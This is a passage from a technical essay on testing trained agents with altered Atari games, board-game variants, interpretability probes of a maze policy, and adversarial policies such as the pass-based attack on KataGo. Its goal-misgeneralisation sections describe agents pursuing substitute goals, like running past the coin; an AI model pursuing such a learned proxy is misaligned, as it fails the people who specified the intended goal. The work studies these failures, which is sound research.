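| Change | PPO on the original | Same agents on the changed game | New agents trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
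| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the new agents did about as well on the new version as the old agents had on the original. The old agents therefore failed because of what they had learned, not because the algorithm couldn't learn to play the new version. This holds even for Ms. Pac-Man, where the human results were ambiguous.

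The last two rows are different because removing the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo also removes the points an agent gets for punching monkeys. The change helps people, who can climb to the baby safely, and their scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But new agents trained on this version for 10 million frames scored nothing, presumably because they seldom or never reached a reward they could learn from. The old agents' score of 0 could therefore reflect a missing skill, since they had never learned the route to the top, so it doesn't show that they relied on the monkeys as a cue for where to go. HackAtari can also start the kangaroo on a higher floor, which would show whether an agent can at least finish the climb.

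Colour changes need separate treatment because they may stop the network from finding the objects. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. When they coloured all the bricks red, PPO scored 413. PPO could evidently handle a new colour as long as the paddle and ball looked familiar. The first result shows a serious weakness in how the network recognises objects, but it can't be used to judge the network's tactics.

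A colour test should also control for how much of the screen changes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two suitable edits for Breakout. One recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. If only one edit makes the agent play worse, the amount of change cannot explain the difference.

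Agents that receive simplified object input help to distinguish failures to recognise objects from failures to play. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that received masks, or blocks marking where the objects are, instead of the full picture. In Boxing, giving the player's character a red body lowered ordinary PPO's score from 99 to −1, but an agent that received only the outlines of the objects' positions stayed at 96. With the frozen paddle in Pong, the same type of agent fell from 19 to 12, far less than ordinary PPO did. But when the cars stopped in Freeway, it fell from 33 to 0, which unfamiliar colours can't explain. Agents that choose their moves through named concepts did better still, with losses under 30% in 9 of the 15 games, though they also failed some changes to the gameplay. Object-based input helps, but only partly, because a policy can receive the exact position of every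 object and still rely on the wrong one.

A follow-up from October 2026, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), makes such comparisons much easier. It provides more than 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch, so testers can edit the rules directly instead of searching for memory cells. They can, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't keep in its editable memory. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and found that most modifications lowered the agents' scores, including some that simplified the game or only swapped the images of objects. Training from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so it is now practical to train a new agent on every variation as a control.

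The rewritten games aren't exact copies, and small differences in timing or randomness are enough to prevent an agent trained on the original from transferring directly to the rewrite, or the reverse, so a tester has to train and test within the same version. *JAXtari* also warns that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes a fall in score ambiguous. It recommends reporting changes to the picture, the dynamics and the reward separately, and distinguishing changes that make the game easier from those that make it harder.

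### Skilful play towards the wrong goal

The platform game CoinRun allows a clearer test of goal misgeneralisation than Kangaroo does. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. A program generates each level afresh, so the agent can't memorise a route.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

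The raw success rate doesn't show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

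Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, calculating how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The two teams scored their runs differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished the wrong goal from a loss of skill by counting how often agents died or got stuck, which indicated a failure of skill, and how often they reached the end of the level without the coin, which indicated that their skills had carried over but their goal had not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar check in three maze games. It scores each agent on both the intended goal and the substitute, using levels that separate the two.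 The agents that did badly at the intended goal still did well at the substitute, although they had never received a reward for it.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be the agent's path through the game. They compare two explanations of it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first probability is a sum over every possible goal R of the probability that a player pursuing R would take the path, weighted by the prior probability η(R). The second is the corresponding sum over policies d, which need not pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

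On a small grid, a policy that always walked to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 if assumed to be goal-seeking and 30 if assumed to be arbitrary. A smaller number means the assumption explains the policy better, and the probability that this policy was goal-seeking was 99.99%. For a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere, the numbers were 72 and 69, and the probability was about 7%. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in bigger games, so in practice investigators count outcomes instead.

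We can know that an agent has the wrong goal without knowing which goal it has. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" both explain the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, yet the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone who examined only one would have misdescribed the other.

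### Which kinds of variety help

CoinRun's training levels differed in layout and appearance, but the coin was always at the end, so this variety did not help the agent learn that the coin was the goal. Training levels need to vary in ways that separate the intended goal from its substitutes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and random placement in more levels helped further.

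Some substitutes are harder to remove. In another experiment, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner at test time wherever the cheese was. Training with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger region around the corner gradually improved the agent's behavior, but it kept using location as a guide, even though location had become unreliable, until the region was quite large.

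An agent can also learn to pursue a step toward the real goal instead of the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game where keys open chests and only the chests earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy, and nothing taught the agent when to stop. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

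Training sometimes leaves the intended goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a mistake only if the designer meant "line" and not "yellow", and the training data didn't show which was meant. An investigator should therefore write down the intended answer before running such a test.

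The order in which an agent trains on goals can also change how it generalises. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on one goal and then another, each combining features such as a shape. If the goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A list of everything in the training data, without the order, is therefore not enough to predict which goal an agent has learned.

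### Finding a goal inside the maze network

Behaviour alone also doesn't show whether a mouse that walks past the cheese fails to register where it is, or registers it and goes elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During that network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right.

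In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner. A statistical model that used only the distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes diverged predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests that the network has more than one goal and that seeing the cheese nearby favours one of them.

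About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these by eye and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels influenced the mouse's moves or merely correlated with the cheese's position, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. They then checked whether the most probable move changed at the square where the routes parted.

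Swapping in the channels' activations from a second maze changed the agent's move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place swaps are the control, because they measure the disruption caused by swapping itself. The difference is good evidence that the channels affect moves by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

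The researchers could then redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, to +5.5. The mouse often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was harder to direct to places far from its usual route to the top right corner. The original network similarly ignores real cheese that lies far from the corner. These failures don't necessarily mean that it can't locate the cheese, because a network can contain a clear signal of a location and still send the mouse towards the corner.

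To measure their control, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how readily the mouse followed the direct path to each target. For a path of *n* steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the measure is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found, and someone who deleted the 11 channels and still saw the mouse reach the cheese could not conclude that those channels had played no part.

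## Changing the starting position, rules or size of a board game

The rules of a board game are explicit and easy to change, whereas changing an Atari game can require searching the console's memory. This also makes it easy to test a policy on changes it can't fairly be expected to handle. The table separates four kinds of change that people often confuse, and lists what can reasonably be expected of a policy after its training has finished.

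| Change | Example | What the input reveals | Fair expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual position, same rules | Chess with three white queens | Everything that matters | Legal, strong moves |
| New starting position | Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns | Nearly everything (castling works slightly differently) | Legal, sound moves, without help from memorised openings |
| New objective | Nim in which taking the last object loses | Often nothing | Good play only if the input states the objective and training varied it |
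| Larger board | Nim with seven heaps instead of five | Everything, if the network can accept the larger input | Good play if the policy computes a general rule |

Giving the policy an input that describes the change matters most when the objective is new. For instance, the policies for the one-pile game had no input for the limit on each move. Adding one after training would not help, because a network learns nothing about an input that did not vary during training.

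Many networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so they can't be used directly on a larger board. Researchers therefore often train a new network for each size, which tests the learning method rather than any one policy. Plaat draws a similar distinction between AlphaZero's design, which could learn chess, shogi and Go, and a network trained for chess, which can't play Go well. It would be odd to call the chess network brittle for that reason.

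### A chess network on boards it had never seen

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, covers the first three kinds of change. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. The transformer had 270 million parameters and received each position as a line of text. Its training data contained about 528 million positions from 10 million online games, with each position labelled with Stockfish's best move.

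The training data excluded about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. In these positions, a player has more pieces of some type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The test could then use such positions, since the network had seen none in training.

The network plays without search. It chooses the most probable of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one. Each row below covers about 1,000 positions.

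| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
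| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The puzzles give the fairest comparison because each one usually has a single good move. The network's accuracy was only about three percentage points lower on puzzles with unfamiliar material, and the share of whole puzzles it solved fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

The larger drops are harder to interpret. A player with an extra queen often has many ways to win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not necessarily a mistake. The positions with extra pieces also come mostly from late in the game, while the ordinary ones come from every stage. A comparison with late positions that have no promoted pieces would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

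In the deliberately extreme boards with many knights, White had a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten on 13.8% of these boards. If a board offers 60 legal moves, a random legal move would be in the top ten about 17% of the time, so by this measure the network did no better than chance. But White can win such positions in many ways, and playing them out would show whether the network can still force checkmate.

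### Chess960 and Horde

Agreement with the engine can also make play look better than it is. A Chess960 game starts with at most 20 legal moves, and both the network and Stockfish rarely moved a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12 likely moves. A random choice among 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is only slightly better than chance. Its 22.7% agreement with Stockfish's first choice is better evidence of skill, since chance would give about 8%.

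The moves suggest that the network kept its old opening habits. It advanced the pawn on the c-file or d-file by two squares in 695 of the 959 starting positions, while Stockfish did so in only 267.

The loss of strength was clearer in full games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so poor opening moves by the network can't explain the difference.

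Against opponents on the chess site Lichess, the shuffled start seemed to weaken the network much less. Its rating was 1550 in fast games of ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960, which put it ahead of 48.5% and 42.9% of players respectively. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings, so the shuffled start weakens them too, while an engine that searches for each move suffers less. This is plausible, but the opponents also differed. They had an average rating of 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960, and 14% of the ordinary games were against people, compared with 57% of the Chess960 games.

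Horde changes the objective as well as the pieces. White has 36 pawns and no king, and wins by checkmate. Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing all of White's. The missing king shows that the game is not standard chess, but nothing in the network's training could have taught it which rules apply instead. About 96% of its moves were legal, yet it won only 15% of its 500 games and finished last, behind five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants.

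Mészáros and colleagues note that the network did better as Black, the side with the new objective. Their results table implies 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 in 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours.) This is weak evidence of adaptation, because Black won about 58% of all games in the tournament. The weakest Fairy-Stockfish gained more from playing Black, with 93 wins compared with 40 as White. Capturing pieces is also usually a good idea in ordinary chess, so a habit learned there suited the new objective. A variant in which players try to lose their pieces would distinguish that habit from real adaptation.

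### Why legal play can survive when good play does not

An ordinary chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice from the network's 1,968 outputs would be legal only about 1.5% of the time. Choosing a legal move even 90.2% of the time therefore requires considerable knowledge of how the pieces move.

Most of what the network learns about legal moves carries over to strange boards because it concerns one piece and the squares around it. For example, a knight moves the same way whether the board has two knights or fifteen. The network is also trained on legality constantly, because every training example shows a legal move, whatever the position.

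The network's errors fit this explanation. It made only four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles of the removed types, and each time it tried to move a pinned piece, one that must stay where it is to shield its king. Recognising a pin requires relating at least three pieces. The network still usually handled pins correctly, since 342 of the puzzles contained one.

Choosing a good move depends on many more relationships than choosing a legal one, including how the opponent can reply. Without search, the network has to rely on what it learned about similar positions, and its training had included no positions like the boards with many knights. A high rate of legal moves is therefore poor evidence of sound strategy. It also doesn't rule out illegal moves in positions that an opponent has chosen to provoke them.

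### Nim and the binary sum

Simple arithmetic identifies every winning move in Nim, whereas in chess it can be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar move is bad. Nim players take turns removing objects from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last object wins.

To find a winning move, write each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. The result is the nim-sum, with a 1 for every column that has an odd count and a 0 for every column that has an even one. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

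| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

A player wins by making every column even. Here the player must change one heap's digits in the eights, twos and ones columns. This turns the heap of 9 from 1001 into 0010, or 2, so the winning move takes seven objects. It is the only winning move because the same change would make any other heap larger, which the rules forbid.

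The opponent must now change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make the columns even again by changing a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. An empty table has only even columns, so the first player eventually takes the last object.

In a nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy head trained by Zhou and Riis gave a probability of 97.4% to a losing move. The move took eight objects from the heap of 9, when taking seven would have won. It left heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1, so the opponent can win by removing the heap of 3 and then copying each move in the matching heap.

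### What happens as the board grows

Zhou and Riis (*Machine Learning*, 2026) trained separate AlphaZero-style agents on three board sizes. Each agent's network received a row of 1s for objects still present and 0s for objects already taken, with a marker between heaps. It processed the row with an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The memory had 128 units for every board size.

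| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | How often the value head picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| The same, plus 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| The same, plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The largest board is still tiny by the standards of chess. The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions generally rose during training, although the seven-heap agent's rating levelled off late in the run. Someone who watched only the ratings could have concluded that this agent was learning the game, even though its value head was no more accurate than chance.

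More search didn't rescue it. From the seven-heap starting position, one can win by taking 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. After more than four million visits, these moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the total. (Zhou and Riis list a third winning move, taking 7 from the heap of 9, but the nim-sum shows that it loses. Taking 3 from that heap wins.)

Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. If a network reads every digit in a column except one, and the missing digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its guess about the column's parity is no better than chance. Training improves a network through many small corrections, which works well when partial knowledge already reduces the error. In chess or Go, for example, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead.

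Self-play adds to the problem because when an untrained agent blunders from a winning position, the training data labels that position a loss. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which parity predictions were no better than chance when a modest share of the training labels were wrong. If the value head's estimates are no better than chance, they can't guide the search, and the search then produces no useful training targets for the policy head.

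Two controls support part of this account. The first is the lookup table, which outperformed the network's policy head on five heaps. The second is a game in which players could take objects only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one at a time to make them last. With the same input format and training method, the network learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the software worked and the input was readable. But this game is much easier in every respect, so it can't isolate parity as the cause. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every kind of network, and that theirs was sensitive to the order of the heaps, which makes no difference in Nim.

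### Changing the input, the training signal or the search

A neural network can represent the winning rule for Nim even when training fails to learn it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights come directly from the rule, without training. It never loses from any of the 448 winning positions with three heaps of up to seven objects.

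Riis (2024) shows in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity for inputs of every size. The result doesn't rule out a network that computes parity for one particular size, and it doesn't predict what a network will learn in practice. Riis also describes ways around this theoretical limit, including processing the board row by row with a memory and showing the network the previous position as well as the current one.

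The second method works because it replaces a calculation over the whole board with a comparison of two successive positions. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, where every binary column contains an even number of 1s, and the opponent reduces the 3 to 1. This changes only that heap's twos digit. Removing the heap of 2 changes the same digit in another heap and restores the balance. In Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network given only the current position stayed near chance, but a network also given the previous position could learn this rule. The shortcut works only if the earlier position was balanced, so learning it isn't full mastery of Nim.

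Extra positions did not help in Chomp, another game that Kong and colleagues studied. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. The figures show how often each agent chose a correct move in games against itself, counting only positions where a winning move existed.

| Agent | 9 × 10 board | 10 × 11 board |
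|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero training | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Also sees recent positions | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| Also trains on a solver's moves | 94.8% | 100% |

All three agents used the same search method, so the last row suggests that much of the problem lay in what the networks learned from self-play. The agent trained on the solver's moves still made a mistake in 6 of 35 cases when starting from randomly generated positions on the larger board.

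Chomp also shows that size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. A 10 × 10 board has more squares than a 9 × 10 board, yet in a sample game on the square board the ordinary agent found a correct move on every turn where one existed. Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. An investigator who varies only the size may miss such changes in the winning strategy.

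Extra search helps only if the policy head gives the right move some chance. In a six-heap Nim position, Zhou and Riis's agent gave its highest-rated losing move a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move had received 53.7% of the search's visits after about 65,000 visits, and 99.1% after four million. A different kind of search can also help. In one chess position, Leela Chess Zero examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Zhou and Riis note that a conventional engine, which doesn't depend on a policy head to suggest moves, would typically find it almost at once.

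### Language models in unfamiliar games

Unlike a fixed chess or Nim network, a language model can work out new rules as it plays, and the best ones now do this very well. ARC-AGI-3 tests them on small grid games that come with no rules or stated goal. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified result on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its reasoning between requests (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Much of the apparent lack of skill therefore came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings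 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model. An open-source model running on a single graphics processor also scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard by testing guesses about the rules and keeping notes on the results (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). These results don't show how well a model copes with an altered version of a game it knows. One suitable test, from *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), disguises Nim as a row of light bulbs that players dim. Every position and move has an exact counterpart in the original, so a model that plays well only when it recognises the name "Nim" should do worse.

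## Training an opponent to find the agent's weaknesses

An investigator can also leave the game unchanged and train a second agent, the adversary, by rewarding it for beating the agent under test, the victim. Every position in their games arises through legal play, so nobody can dismiss a loss as the product of an impossible board. The investigator doesn't need to suspect a particular weakness, because the training searches for one.

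### What an adversary measures

The best possible adversary's gain against the victim, minus its gain when both sides play perfectly, would give the victim's exact exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, this can be worked out by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent always plays | Average result for the opponent |
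|---|---|
| Paper | 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 |
| Rock | 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0 |
| Scissors | 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25 |

An opponent that mixes its moves gets a weighted average of these results, so no mix can do better than always playing paper. Two perfect players average 0 against each other, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 per game. (Some papers add the gains from both seats, which would give 0.5.) Self-play doesn't reveal this weakness, because the policy also averages 0 against a copy of itself.

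In a large game nobody can list all the opponents, so the investigator trains one and records how well it does. Suppose this adversary learns to play paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. It gains 0.15 per game, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.15, although the true value is 0.25. An adversary that got stuck always playing rock would gain nothing, and a careless investigator might report that the policy had no weakness.

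### Freezing the victim

The victim has to stay fixed while the adversary trains. If it kept learning, it might correct a weakness before the adversary could exploit it, and the result wouldn't describe any one version of the victim. Freezing it also turns a two-player game into a single-player one. In the adversary's version of the game, the next situation is

s′ = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π_victim(s),

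where T stands for the rules of the game, a is the adversary's action and b is the victim's. Because π_victim never changes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can treat the victim as part of the environment.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues applied this method to simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversary played the blocker. It could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the runner's network. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the original robots had, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores.

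The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground for the whole game, and the runner fell over without being touched.

One might suspect that any strange opponent would have had this effect. Gleave and colleagues checked by testing the runner against a blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Each won less than 1% of games. (This control doesn't come out so cleanly everywhere. In a penalty shoot-out between two robots, the same crude opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success there needed no clever search.)

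In a second control, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false reading of its opponent's position, fixed at a typical starting pose. As expected, this raised the ordinary blocker's win rate, from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, since a physical obstacle would have stopped the blinded runner too.

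The two runners can't be ranked, because which one does better depends on the opponent. This is related to non-transitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Giving each player a single rating assumes that such cycles are rare. So does hoping that a policy trained to beat ever stronger copies of itself will eventually beat everyone.

Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the runner's network activations in games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable its activations were against other opponents. They were least probable against the adversary. But they were only slightly more probable against a random opponent, which hardly ever won, so unusual activations alone don't explain the runner's falls.

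The method worked better on some victims than on others. In a sumo game, where a robot loses as soon as it falls over, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did badly when both robots had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim. A four-legged body may also be harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

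### Putting the victim inside the search

In board games, an adversary can do better by looking ahead, which requires predicting the victim's replies. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent plays as AlphaZero would. This is reasonable in self-play, but an adversary that searches this way will overlook traps that would work on the victim, because it predicts that the victim will avoid any trap it would avoid itself. An adversary therefore needs to query the victim's policy whenever its search reaches the victim's turn.

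*Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, presents a general method based on this idea. The adversary combines AlphaZero-style training and search with the victim's move probabilities. In games with hidden cards, it also uses those probabilities to infer which cards the victim probably holds. For example, suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and the victim bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. When the victim bets, the probability that it has a strong hand is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

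They first tested the adversary on opponents whose exploitability was already known, as any such investigation should. The table shows results for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The unit is thousandths of the standard opening bet per hand, summed over both seats. The older method, local best response, uses a shallow search and a simple rule for judging hands.

| Victim | Local best response | Learned adversary | Exact value |
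|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Both methods gave lower bounds, as they should, but against random play the older one found less than two-thirds of the possible gain. Its results can also depend heavily on which bet sizes it is allowed to consider. Timbers and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this choice moved its result against one fixed poker policy from −867 to 46. An investigator who chose the wrong bet sizes would have seen the adversary lose heavily to a policy it could beat.

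The learned adversary needs much more computing power, including about 128 specialised chips just to generate games. Wang and colleagues report that it beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go in 90% of games when the copy played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 visits per move. They estimate that, with search, the copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above any human.

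For their own attack on KataGo, Wang and colleagues took the frozen victim from the robot experiments and added a similar search. Their procedure had four main parts:

1. Freeze a KataGo network. The adversary may ask it to evaluate any position but can't read its weights.
2. Start the adversary as a small, untrained network, so that it doesn't simply inherit KataGo's style of play and become a somewhat stronger KataGo.
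3. Play games between the two, and train the adversary only on positions where it was its own turn. Training on the victim's turns as well would teach it to imitate the victim.
4. Raise the victim's strength in stages, because an untrained network loses every game to a strong one and receives no useful reward.

The last attack had 28 stages. It began with an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search and moved to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the researchers gave KataGo 2, 4, 8, and eventually 131,072 visits per move, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

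The adversary's search usually took the victim's replies straight from the victim's policy head, as if the victim never searched. This takes little compute but predicts the replies inaccurately. Running the victim's full search at each of its turns is accurate, but it multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. Simulating only part of that search may be enough. Wang and colleagues found five games in which the adversary had given up a winning position against a victim with a million visits. When the adversary simulated some of the victim's search, it found the right move in all five, and 10 simulated visits were enough in two of them.

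The three projects differ mainly in how much the adversary can learn about its victim:

| | Gleave and colleagues | Timbers and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Simulated robots | Agents for poker, Go and other games | KataGo |
| Access to the victim | Its actions | Its move probabilities | Its network's output for any position |
| Adversary looks ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
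| Victim grows stronger in stages | No | Yes, by searching more | Yes, through later networks and then more search |

### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

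A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the large area KataGo controlled. The adversary could not have saved these stones, and human players would agree to remove them before counting. Under the rules KataGo was using, a computer counts the board as it stands, and an area that contains stones of both colours belongs to nobody. KataGo passed without capturing the stray stones, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost.

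KataGo had trained on versions of these rules, its network received the rules as an input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it behave more like a human player. These facts weaken the objection that KataGo had won by human standards and lost on a technicality. Its score estimates were also badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted an average win of about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

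To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost every game. A little search also protected KataGo, which lost only 15% of games at 8 visits per move. It lost 88% when the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, but at 16 visits even that adversary won only 8%. A report that gave only the 99.9% win rate would have greatly overstated the danger to anyone using KataGo normally.

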